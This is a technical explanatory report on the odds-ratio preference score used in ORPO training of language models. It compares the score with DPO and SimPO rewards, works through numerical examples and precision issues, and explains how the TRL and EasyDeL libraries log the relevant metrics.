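# The odds-ratio preference score in ORPO: what it measures and how accurately it ranks responses without a reference model

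## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and the role of a reference model

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is a method for training language models on human preferences, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed as a simpler alternative to the methods then in use. During training, ORPO gives each response a score that depends only on the probabilities the model being trained assigns to the response's words. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of the same family, compares those probabilities with the probabilities from a second, frozen model, called the reference model. This difference matters for whether better responses get higher scores than worse ones.

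### Token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

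π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens, such products become too small to handle, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives −4.61. Each additional token can only lower this sum, so long responses usually have lower log probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood, written ℓ, which is −1.54 in this example. Exponentiating the average gives about 0.215, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. DPO uses the sum, and ORPO uses the average.

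Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Its data are prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the response's tokens averaged over the response, so lowering it raises ℓ for those responses. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same loss as in the initial training, except that trainers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to predict only the response. One of his suggested exercises fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a human-written dataset. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

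### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, whereas SFT data contain only responses to copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) sets out the standard recipe, in which developers sample two responses from a model that has been through SFT and ask a person which is better. In many newer datasets, a strong language model rates the responses instead.

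Preference labels can be hard to defend. In one pair from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a user wants suggestions for putting heavy things inside a piano to spoil its tuning. The chosen response suggests calling the instrument "a dumpster fire piano" and offers help with taking apart a very heavy one. The rejected response, which many readers would prefer, asks what the user means by heavy and warns that large objects could damage the piano or injure the user.

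To turn such choices into numbers one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, and DPO relies on this. Fitting rewards to data means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which falls as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model this way, then trains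 the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Preference accuracy is a cruder measure than this loss but easier to interpret. It is the share of preference pairs in which a score ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing gets 50%. Only the sign of the score difference counts, so every correctly ranked pair contributes equally, however small or large the difference. Even a perfect score should not be expected to reach 100%, because some labels favour the worse response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and two responses differ in true reward by 1, 27% of the labels on such pairs will do so, and the true reward itself would be only 73% accurate on them.

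### How DPO makes a reward out of two models

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of classic RLHF: maximise the reward, minus β times a measure of how far the policy (the model in training) has moved from a frozen reference model. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

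r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears in both rewards, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference, it cancels. What remains is the reference-ratio reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and DPO trains the policy by putting the difference between two such rewards into the loss above.

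Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward written in this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so never affects comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The reference model provides a baseline, so the reference-ratio reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability, regardless of where that probability started. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected response −30, while the reference model gives them −45 and −28. The policy's probabilities alone would rank the rejected response higher. Relative to the reference model, however, the chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected response has lost 2. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the chosen response ranks higher. A response that was improbable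 from the outset, perhaps because it is long or uses rare words, is not penalized for that.

In DPO, the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model from which the policy starts. At the first step, the two models therefore assign the same probability to every response, so every implicit reward is zero and the score can't rank responses until training changes the policy. The reward also depends on the choice of reference. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference.

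### The problem ORPO set out to solve

Hong and colleagues objected to this arrangement's second model and to its separate SFT stage before preference training. The second model adds computation, because each batch needs four forward passes (two responses through two models), while a method without a reference needs two. In their own comparison on Mistral 7B, one pass through the training data took 12.6 hours with DPO and 5.5 hours with ORPO, not counting the SFT that DPO needs first. Lambert points out that computing and storing the reference model's log probabilities before training avoids some of this burden, since the two models then need not share memory.

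A deeper objection to a separate SFT stage is that SFT can also make rejected responses more probable. In a pilot study, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open language model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preference pairs made up of dialogues with an assistant. For each batch, they recorded the log probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Both rose together over about 15,000 steps, and the rejected responses were sometimes more probable than the chosen ones. The axis of their plot runs from roughly −2.5 to −2.2, which makes sense only for per-token averages and corresponds to a typical token probability of between 8% and 11%.

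This is one run of one small model on one dataset, so the evidence is limited. It does show that SFT on good responses did not make bad ones less likely. Preference accuracy can still improve when both probabilities rise, as long as the probability of the chosen responses rises faster. Hong and colleagues report no preference accuracy for the pilot, so we don't know how many pairs the fine-tuned model put in the wrong order.

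Cross-entropy loss has no term for the rejected response. At each position, it is −Σ tᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the model's probability for token i of the vocabulary, and tᵢ is 1 for the token that comes next in the chosen response and 0 for every other token, so only the correct token's term remains. Raising that token's probability still lowers the total probability of the others, because the probabilities at a position sum to one. Hong and colleagues' inference that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty" to the other tokens is therefore too strong if taken literally.

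In the piano example, the chosen response opens with "Just" and the rejected response with "Depends". Training on the chosen response raises the probability of "Just" at the first position, mostly by taking probability from competing words such as "Depends". But from the second word onward, the rejected response continues a text that begins with "Depends", and the loss never evaluates the model on that text. The probabilities of those later words therefore change only through generalisation. The same weights produce both responses, so an update that makes the model better at predicting conversational English in an assistant's manner will tend to make it better at predicting both.

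That tendency should be stronger when the two responses are more alike, and on the surface they can be very similar. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports mean lengths of about 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, refusal rates of around 72–73% in both groups, and nearly identical distributions of semantic similarity. Neither length nor similarity alone could separate the two groups. These statistics describe the text, not a model's probabilities, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

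Hong and colleagues based their remedy on unlikelihood training, an earlier technique that penalizes a model for giving high probability to tokens on a list of unwanted ones. To stop a model repeating itself, for instance, the list contains the tokens it has recently produced. ORPO needs no such list, because every preference pair already includes an unwanted response. It keeps the SFT loss on the chosen response and adds a weighted penalty based on the odds ratio of the two responses under the policy. A single stage of training, with no reference model, then has to teach the model both how to respond and which responses to avoid.

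DPO's reward is derived from a stated objective that includes the reference model. ORPO's score has no such derivation, and Lambert accordingly describes ORPO as inspired by DPO and not derived from it. This does not make the score a bad one, but it leaves open what a score built from the policy alone measures. A response may be probable under the policy because people would prefer it, or merely because its text is predictable, and without a reference model there is no baseline to help separate the two cases. A further question is how often the score ranks the response people chose above the one they rejected, compared with a reward that uses a reference model.

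## Calculating the odds-ratio score and the ORPO loss

Calculating ORPO's score takes one pass of each response through the policy and a few lines of arithmetic. Most mistakes involve which tokens go into the average, how the computer rounds, or what "reward" and "beta" mean in training software.

### From token probabilities to the loss

The policy processes the prompt and response as one sequence, but only the response should count towards the score, so the first step is to mask the prompt. Programs usually do this by making a copy of the sequence, called the labels, and replacing every token in it that should not count with −100. They also shift the labels by one place, because the model's output at each position predicts the next token. Without the shift, the calculation would compare each token with the prediction for the token after it, and the scores would be meaningless.

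Averaging the log probabilities of the remaining tokens gives the average log-likelihood, ℓ, and its exponential is the per-token likelihood, p = exp(ℓ). Hong and colleagues write p as P(y | x), but an appendix to their paper shows that they mean the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response.

The odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds-ratio score is the logarithm of the odds:

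s = log(p / (1 − p)) = ℓ − log(1 − p)

A response with p = 0.5 scores zero. Scores are positive above that and negative below it.

The rejected response goes through the same steps. Subtracting its score from the chosen response's score gives the margin, s_w − s_l, which is the log odds ratio. The negative log sigmoid turns the margin into a penalty, just as it does with rewards in the Bradley-Terry model:

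L_OR = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

Finally, multiply the penalty by λ and add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

Training minimises the average of this loss over all preference pairs. If the SFT loss covers only the response's tokens, it equals −ℓ_w, so the ORPO loss for a pair depends only on ℓ_w and ℓ_l. A larger λ puts more weight on separating the two responses. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

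### Two worked pairs

Suppose that in pair A the chosen response has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected response −1.0. Their per-token likelihoods are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−1.0) = 0.368. Subtracting these from 1 leaves 0.393 and 0.632, whose logarithms are −0.933 and −0.459. The scores are then

s_w = −0.5 + 0.933 = 0.433

s_l = −1.0 + 0.459 = −0.541

and the margin is 0.974. Working with the odds directly gives the same answer: they are 1.54 and 0.58, their ratio is 2.65, and the logarithm of 2.65 is 0.974. The sigmoid of the margin is 0.726, and its negative logarithm is 0.320. With λ at 0.1 the penalty adds 0.032 to an SFT loss of 0.5, for a total of 0.532.

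If the annotator had preferred the other response, the margin would be −0.974 and the penalty 1.294, about four times as large.

Pair B has the same gap of 0.5 but less probable text, with ℓ_w = −3.0 and ℓ_l = −3.5. The per-token likelihoods are 0.050 and 0.030. At these values log(1 − p) is close to zero, so the scores, −2.949 and −3.469, are close to the average log-likelihoods. The margin is 0.520, the penalty is 0.466, and the total loss with λ = 0.1 is 3.047. The margin is smaller than in pair A because the term −log(1 − p) adds much more when p is high.

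These numbers can also be used to check formulas copied from other sources. In the blog post *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, Jiwoo Hong, the paper's first author, puts a minus sign in front of the whole loss and drops the one inside L_OR. The penalty still has the correct sign, but the post describes L_SFT as the usual negative log-likelihood, so minimising the loss as printed would make the chosen responses *less* likely. On pair A, the post's formula gives −0.468 and the paper's gives 0.532. The two agree only if L_SFT in the post is the log-likelihood itself, without the negative sign.

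### Which tokens count

Code written for DPO usually sums log probabilities, and using those sums in ORPO would be a serious error. Suppose pair A's chosen response has 300 tokens and its rejected response has 100. The sums are −150 and −100, so the rejected response scores higher by 50, and the penalty rises from 0.320 to 50 only because the better answer is longer. Using odds instead of probabilities also makes almost no difference, since exp(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 1 − p is then practically 1. DPO can use sums because it subtracts the reference model's sum for the same response.

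It can be easy to miss whether a function returns sums or averages. EasyDeL is an open-source training library for JAX, a framework for numerical computing. *Source code for easydel.trainers.odds_ratio_preference_optimization_trainer._fn* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) documents its ORPO functions line by line. One of them returns sums by default, but the ORPO trainer sets it to return averages. Anyone who reuses the function in a separate evaluation script has to do the same.

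Computing the score also requires deciding whether to count the end-of-text token, which the model produces in order to stop. Suppose a ten-token answer has ℓ = −0.5. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.9 after it, including that token moves ℓ to −0.46. If the model gives it only 0.01, because the answer was likely to continue, ℓ drops to −0.87 and the score falls from 0.43 to −0.33. On a 200-token answer, the same 0.01 probability would move ℓ only to −0.52. There is a good case for counting the token, because knowing when to stop is part of answering well, but treating both responses alike matters most.

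Code sometimes masks the final end-of-text token by accident. Many models have no separate padding token and use the end-of-text token to pad short sequences to a common length. Code that masks every token with that ID also masks the one that ends the response. Masking by position avoids this problem.

Truncating an example removes its end-of-text token along with the rest of the text past the limit. Hong and colleagues truncated HH-RLHF examples to 1,024 tokens and examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model responses, to 2,048. They also discarded examples whose prompts exceeded 1,024 tokens. This leaves at least 1,024 tokens for the response in UltraFeedback, but in HH-RLHF a 1,000-token prompt would leave only 24.

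Many people train with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models, which has a stricter default length limit. The library's *ORPO Trainer* documentation gives the default as 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together. A 300-token prompt with a 900-token response fits within Hong and colleagues' limit for UltraFeedback but exceeds TRL's default by 176 tokens. If truncation shortens the response, ℓ is calculated only from its opening, and the longer of the two responses loses more. Two evaluations of the same model on the same pairs can therefore give different results just because their length limits differ.

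Hong and colleagues also removed pairs in which one response was empty or both were identical. Identical responses have a margin of zero under any model, so they carry no preference information. An empty response has no tokens to average, so EasyDeL's code would divide zero by zero. The same would happen if a long prompt left no room for any of the response.

The SFT loss and the odds-ratio score can use different token masks. In Zare Chavoshi's code for models that read prompt and response as one sequence, the SFT loss covers every token except padding, including the prompt. If a 100-token prompt has an average log-probability of −2.0 and a 50-token response averages −0.5, the SFT loss is 1.5 instead of 0.5. The odds-ratio score stays the same, but the penalty becomes a smaller part of the total loss. The SFT loss also no longer equals −ℓ_w, so ℓ_w is available from the score calculation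 but not from the logged SFT loss.

### Rounding errors when p is close to 1

The formula for s contains log(1 − p), which approaches minus infinity as p approaches 1. In exact arithmetic p never reaches 1, but rounding can make it equal 1. In float32, the standard 32-bit number format, the values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so if ℓ is −10⁻⁸, exp(ℓ) rounds to exactly 1. Then log(1 − p) becomes minus infinity and the score becomes plus infinity. If this happens to both responses in a pair, the margin is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and a single such pair can ruin a training run.

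The 16-bit format bfloat16 is much less precise, so any p above roughly 0.998 rounds to 1. Hugging Face's trainer turns on bfloat16 by default, but mixed-precision training in PyTorch, the framework TRL is built on, normally computes logarithms and exponentials in float32.

EasyDeL calculates the term as log1p(−exp(ℓ)), where log1p(z) is a library function for log(1 + z) that stays accurate when z is close to zero. This improves precision when p is tiny, but the error there was harmless. It does not help when p is close to 1, because exp(ℓ) rounds to 1 before log1p is applied.

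The form log(−expm1(ℓ)) is better in that case. The function expm1(z) calculates exp(z) − 1 without first rounding exp(z), so for ℓ = −10⁻⁸ it gives a term of −18.4 and a finite score of 18.4. A common rule is to use the expm1 form when ℓ is above −0.693 (p above one half) and the log1p form otherwise. If ℓ has rounded to zero, neither form works, and the remaining option is to cap ℓ slightly below zero.

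The last step also has a numerically stable form. EasyDeL takes the sigmoid of the margin and then the logarithm of the result, which fails in float32 once the margin falls below about −100 because the sigmoid rounds to zero. Writing the penalty as log(1 + exp(−margin)) and computing it with a library's softplus function avoids this. Such margins hardly ever occur when log-likelihoods are averaged, but could easily occur when they are summed.

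The risk is with one-word answers and text that the model has memorised, where p can be close to 1. For ordinary prose, p is much lower, and it was around 0.1 in Hong and colleagues' pilot study.

### What TRL's logs report

TRL's trainer records several numbers during training and evaluation, and its "rewards" are not odds-ratio scores. Hugging Face defines `rewards/chosen` as the policy's mean log probabilities for the chosen responses, scaled by beta. The log odds appear under other names. With beta at 0.1, its default, and the SFT loss taken over response tokens only, the two worked pairs would produce these entries:

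| Name in the logs | What it is | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | beta · ℓ_w | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| `rewards/rejected` | beta · ℓ_l | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| `rewards/margins` | beta · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `rewards/accuracies` | 1 if ℓ_w > ℓ_l, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `log_odds_chosen` | s_w − s_l | 0.974 | 0.520 |
| `log_odds_ratio` | log σ(s_w − s_l) | −0.320 | −0.466 |
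| `nll_loss` | SFT loss | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Hugging Face's phrase "mean log probabilities" is ambiguous, because the mean could be over tokens or only over the responses in a batch. Zare Chavoshi's EasyDeL code uses the same metric names and multiplies beta by the per-token average. Hong and colleagues likewise describe the published training logs for their Mistral models as average log probabilities. EasyDeL is a separate project from TRL, so its code supports the per-token reading but doesn't prove it. The size of the logged rewards would show which reading is correct for a particular run. With beta at 0.1, a 200-token response with an average log probability of −1.0 per token has a reward of −0.1 if the software averages over tokens and −20 if it sums.

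The logged reward margin is 0.05 for both pairs, even though their log odds ratios differ by almost a factor of two. The quantity that ORPO's penalty uses is logged as `log_odds_chosen`. Since s always rises when ℓ rises, both put any two responses in the same order, so `rewards/accuracies` is the preference accuracy of the odds-ratio score, apart from rounding. EasyDeL counts ties as errors.

The name `log_odds_ratio` is misleading because the entry is the log sigmoid of the log odds ratio, so it is always negative. The tutorial *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth* describes it as the mean log odds ratio. A reader who took that literally would conclude from pair A's value of −0.320 that the model favoured the rejected response.

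The "beta" setting in TRL is the paper's λ, which Hugging Face notes is called alpha in the paper's code. It differs from the β in DPO, which scales the reward inside the sigmoid. EasyDeL's documentation confuses the two. It gives the loss as the negative log sigmoid of beta times the log odds ratio, while the library's code multiplies by beta outside the log sigmoid. For pair A with beta at 0.1, the documented formula gives a penalty of 0.646 and the code gives 0.032. Adding a scaling factor inside the sigmoid is a legitimate variation, but the original ORPO loss doesn't have one.

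Because TRL also multiplies the logged rewards by beta, doubling λ doubles every reward and reward margin even if the model is unchanged. Margins from runs with different beta values are comparable only after each is divided by its own beta. The margin measures only how far the policy separates responses that other writers or models have already produced, so Hugging Face overstates its meaning when it tells users that a rising margin means the model is "generating better responses over time".

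### Whether the software is still maintained

TRL still includes the ORPO trainer in 2026, but with no promise of stability. Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that the developers moved it to the library's experimental section in late 2025, so scripts now have to import it from `trl.experimental.orpo`. In late August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* still listed it as experimental. By then the trainer for KTO, another preference method, had lost that label, and DPO's trainer did not have it either. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in this section may change or be removed in any release without notice, and advises against relying on it for production work.

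Between March and May 2026, the separate limit on prompt length and the setting for which end of an overlong prompt to keep disappeared from the options in Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*. Upgrading the library could therefore change the scores of long examples even if the model and data stay the same. The original code from Hong and colleagues is a poor fallback for anyone who wants active support. When an index of open-source projects last checked the repository, in August 2024, the latest change was from 31 May 2024. To make a measurement repeatable, it is safer to record the TRL version and the length limits, and to calculate s directly from the token log probabilities.

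## What the odds-ratio score measures

The odds-ratio score depends on a response only through its average log-likelihood, ℓ. Converting ℓ into log odds changes how far apart two responses are, but never which one is ahead. To see why, write the score as a function of ℓ and differentiate:

s = ℓ − log(1 − exp(ℓ))

ds/dℓ = 1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p)

Since p is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is always greater than 1. The response with the higher ℓ therefore has the higher s, regardless of the prompt or the responses' lengths.

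### The same ranking as SimPO, with different margins

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), another method without a reference model, uses the reward β · ℓ (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). On the same weights, this reward and the odds-ratio score rank every pair in the same order, so their preference accuracies are equal. The likelihood-ranking accuracies that Meng and colleagues report therefore also apply to the odds-ratio score on the same models. SimPO's loss also subtracts a target margin γ, which encourages the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by at least γ, but γ is not part of the reward.

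This equality holds only for a single set of weights. Models trained with ORPO and SimPO will differ, and their accuracies may too. An ORPO model can rank responses by ℓ alone, which avoids computing log(1 − p) and the rounding problems that come with it.

The size of the margins does change, and the slope gives the amount:

| p | ℓ | s | Slope 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.303 | −2.197 | 1.11 |
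| 0.50 | −0.693 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | 2.197 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 4.595 | 100 |

In both worked pairs from the previous section, ℓ_w exceeds ℓ_l by 0.5. In pair A, the slope of the log odds rises from 1.58 at the rejected response to 2.54 at the chosen one, so the log odds ratio is 0.974. In pair B, the slope is between 1.03 and 1.05, and the log odds ratio is 0.520. SimPO's reward gives both pairs the same margin, 0.5β.

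Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, derive a lower bound from this stretching. The log odds ratio is at least (ℓ_w − ℓ_l)/(1 − p_l), which is 0.791 for pair A and 0.516 for pair B. They conclude that ORPO's penalty acts roughly like DPO's loss with length normalisation, no reference model and a β that varies from pair to pair. They state the bound only for pairs in which the chosen response has the higher ℓ, but it holds for all pairs because the slope of s increases with ℓ, so the curve never falls below any of its tangents. With pair A's labels swapped, for example, the log odds ratio is −0.974, which is above the bound of −1.27.

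Because of the stretching, average margins can be misleading. Suppose a test set consists of pair A, ranked correctly, and pair B with its labels swapped. Accuracy is 50% and the average difference in ℓ is zero, but the average log odds ratio is 0.227 because pair A contains more predictable text.

Hong and colleagues see the stretching as an advantage. They drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared each pair's log probability ratio with its log odds ratio. The log odds ratios were more widely spread (their exact standard deviation is 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the log probability ratios). The odds form can therefore reach a given margin with a smaller difference between the two responses' probabilities. If the rejected response has ℓ = −1.0, a plain log-likelihood margin of 1 would require the model to predict every token of the chosen response with certainty,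 while a log odds ratio of 1 requires only p_w = 0.613.

Uniform draws exaggerate this advantage for ordinary prose because half of them are above 0.5. For pair B's rejected response, a margin of 1 requires p_w = 0.082 with the probability ratio and 0.078 with the odds ratio. The per-token likelihoods in Hong and colleagues' pilot study were around 0.1, where the choice of ratio makes little difference to the margin.

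### What "odds" can mean for an average

In the odds-ratio score, p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it, which would be right if p were the probability of generating the whole response. Pair A's chosen response has odds of 1.54, so on their reading the model would produce it in 61% of attempts. If the response has 200 tokens, its actual probability is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

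The values of p for different responses to the same prompt can also add up to more than 1, which is impossible for probabilities. For example, two responses can both have p = 0.607, for a total of 1.21. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that a length-normalised probability is "no longer a strict probability measure".

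ORPO calculates the odds as p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If every token had the same probability, these would be the odds of the model picking the response's next token over all the alternatives. Real token probabilities vary, and the geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the lowest. Suppose nine tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.0001. At a randomly chosen position, the model picks the response's token 81% of the time, which is odds of 4.3. But p is only 0.36, so ORPO's odds are 0.57. One surprising name or typing error can lower the odds this much in an otherwise predictable sentence.

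Using the response's true probability, π, would make the reading literally correct, but the odds ratio would then nearly equal the ordinary probability ratio, as with the summed log probabilities in the previous section. Even for a ten-token answer with ℓ = −0.5, π is 0.0067, and log(1 − π) changes the score by only 0.007.

Except for very short answers, the odds form therefore matters only because ORPO averages over length, which keeps p large enough for 1 − p to be noticeably below 1. For a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, p and π are equal and Hong and colleagues' reading is correct.

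### The chance that it was the chosen one, given exactly one

There is another way to read the formula as a probability, and this one is exact. Writing the sigmoid of the log odds ratio in terms of p_w and p_l gives

σ(s_w − s_l) = p_w(1 − p_l) / [p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)]

Imagine tossing two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p_w and one with probability p_l. Ignore every round in which both or neither land heads. In the remaining rounds, σ(s_w − s_l) is how often the head belongs to the first coin. For the two worked pairs, the possible results are:

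| Result | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the chosen response's coin only | 38.3% | 4.8% |
| Heads on the rejected response's coin only | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Heads on both | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Heads on neither | 24.9% | 92.2% |
| Share for the chosen response when exactly one is heads | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| p_w / (p_w + p_l) | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The last row is the sigmoid of the plain log-likelihood gap, which equals the chosen response's share when a double head counts for both sides. In pair A, double heads make up more than a fifth of all rounds, so leaving them out increases the chosen response's share considerably. Pair B has almost no double heads, so its margin barely increases.

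*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) formalizes this reading. It treats "this response is a valid answer to the prompt" as a true-or-false statement weighted by the model's probability for the response. ORPO's penalty then corresponds to the rule that if the rejected response is valid, the chosen one must be too, given that exactly one of them is valid. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), whose penalty uses the plain probability ratio, corresponds to the same rule, given only that at least one of them is valid.

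Because of this condition, ORPO's penalty can be small even when the chosen response is improbable, provided that the rejected one is even less probable. This follows from an identity in which Gorbatovski and colleagues relate ORPO to Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which also uses odds but scores the two responses separately. ASFT's penalty is −log p_w − log(1 − p_l), the negative log of the table's top row. ORPO's penalty is ASFT's plus the log of the probability that exactly one coin lands heads. For pair A, this gives 0.959 − 0.638 = 0.320. For pair B, ASFT's penalty is 3.03 and ORPO's is only 0.466.

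This interpretation explains the formula, not how people choose between responses. It also can't describe text generation, because a model can't produce both responses on a single attempt. Richardson and colleagues avoid this problem by interpreting the formula in terms of whether answers are valid, since two answers can both be valid. They leave out the SFT loss and leave open whether the probabilities are length-normalised, so their analysis applies to the odds-ratio penalty and not to the complete ORPO loss.

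### Where the scores come from

DPO derives its reward from the RLHF objective described earlier, which penalizes moving away from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give that penalty as β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over responses that the policy generates. The derivation shows that any policy maximizes this objective when the reward is that policy's own reference-ratio reward.

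The odds-ratio score has no such origin. Hong and colleagues chose it for its expected behaviour in training.

ORPO doesn't fit the formula for ΨPO, a general objective that applies some function to the difference between two reference-ratio rewards, although Raheja and Pochhi list it as a special case. Suppose training raises the average log-likelihoods of two equally long responses from pair B's values to pair A's. Both rise by 2.5, so with a fixed reference model the difference between their reference-ratio rewards stays the same. ORPO's penalty falls from 0.466 to 0.320, so it can't be a function of that difference alone.

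ORPO's penalty does share the Bradley-Terry form with DPO's loss, with s in place of the reward. When the set of possible responses is finite, s can also express any Bradley-Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt, as DPO's reward can. The following derivation is original to this report, so readers should check the steps themselves.

Take a prompt with at least two possible responses and any reward r. The aim is to find a policy whose odds-ratio scores are r(y) + c, where c is the same for every response. Undoing the log odds gives p(y) = σ(r(y) + c). Since p is a geometric mean over the response's |y| tokens, the probability of the whole response is σ(r(y) + c) raised to the power |y|. These probabilities have to sum to one:

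Σ σ(r(y) + c)^|y| = 1, summing over all responses y

When c is very low, every term is close to 0, and so is the sum. As c increases, every term rises continuously towards 1, and the sum rises towards the number of responses, which is at least two. The sum therefore equals 1 for exactly one value of c. That value defines a valid policy, and c cancels in any comparison of two responses to the prompt. A limit on response length makes the set of responses finite. If the end-of-text token counts as part of each response, a sufficiently flexible language model can represent the resulting policy by splitting each response's probability into token probabilities.

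The lack of a derivation does not limit which preferences the odds-ratio score can express, but this score and DPO's lead to different policies for the same reward. Suppose only two answers are possible, each one token long, and the better one has a reward higher by 1. The two probabilities sum to one, so the odds-ratio scores are negatives of each other and must be 0.5 and −0.5. This gives the better answer a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622. With DPO, β = 1 and a uniform reference model (one that gives both answers the same probability), the better answer has a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, which is also how often people pick it in the Bradley-Terry model.

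No single value of DPO's β reproduces the odds-ratio score in every case, because the matching value depends on how many answers there are and how probable each one is. With two one-token answers, a β of 2 also gives 0.622. If a third one-token answer is added with the same reward as the worse of the first two, the odds-ratio score gives the better answer a probability of 0.485 and the others 0.257 each, which matches a β of 1.58. As the number of answers grows and each becomes less probable, the matching β approaches 1.

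The policies differ more when all responses have the same reward. DPO's solution is then the reference model itself. Under the odds-ratio score, all responses must have the same p, which makes short ones more probable. With one answer of one token and another of two, the condition becomes p + p² = 1, so the short answer has a probability of 0.618 and the long one 0.382. If every possible string of tokens had the same reward, nearly all the policy's output would be gibberish, whereas DPO would still write like its reference model. In ORPO, the SFT loss has to push the policy towards sensible text.

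At least for one-token answers, one can work backwards from the score to an objective, which is the expected reward plus the sum, over all answers, of −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), where π is each answer's probability. When this objective is maximised, the odds-ratio score, log(π/(1 − π)), equals the reward minus a constant. This derivation is also original to this report. It gives the score little support, because the added term pulls every answer's probability towards one half, and there is no obvious reason to want that.

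### What the reference model subtracts

Richardson and colleagues write the margins of DPO and ORPO in a way that makes them look alike. Leaving out β and the question of length normalisation, both start with the policy's log probability ratio and subtract a second log ratio:

DPO: log(p_w/p_l) − log(p_ref,w/p_ref,l)

ORPO: log(p_w/p_l) − log((1 − p_w)/(1 − p_l))

Algebraically, ORPO replaces the reference model's ratio with a term computed from the policy, but this term can't change which response ranks higher. Whenever p_w is greater than p_l, 1 − p_w is smaller than 1 − p_l, so subtracting the term always widens the existing margin. In pair A, it adds 0.474 to a margin of 0.5. The reference model's ratio comes from separate weights and can favor either response, so subtracting it can reverse the ranking.

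Consider a pair in which both responses have 200 tokens:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's total log probability | −300 | −250 | −50 |
| Policy's total log probability | −290 | −260 | −30 |
| Change from reference to policy | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| Policy's average log-likelihood, ℓ | −1.45 | −1.30 | −0.15 |
| Odds-ratio score, s | −1.18 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

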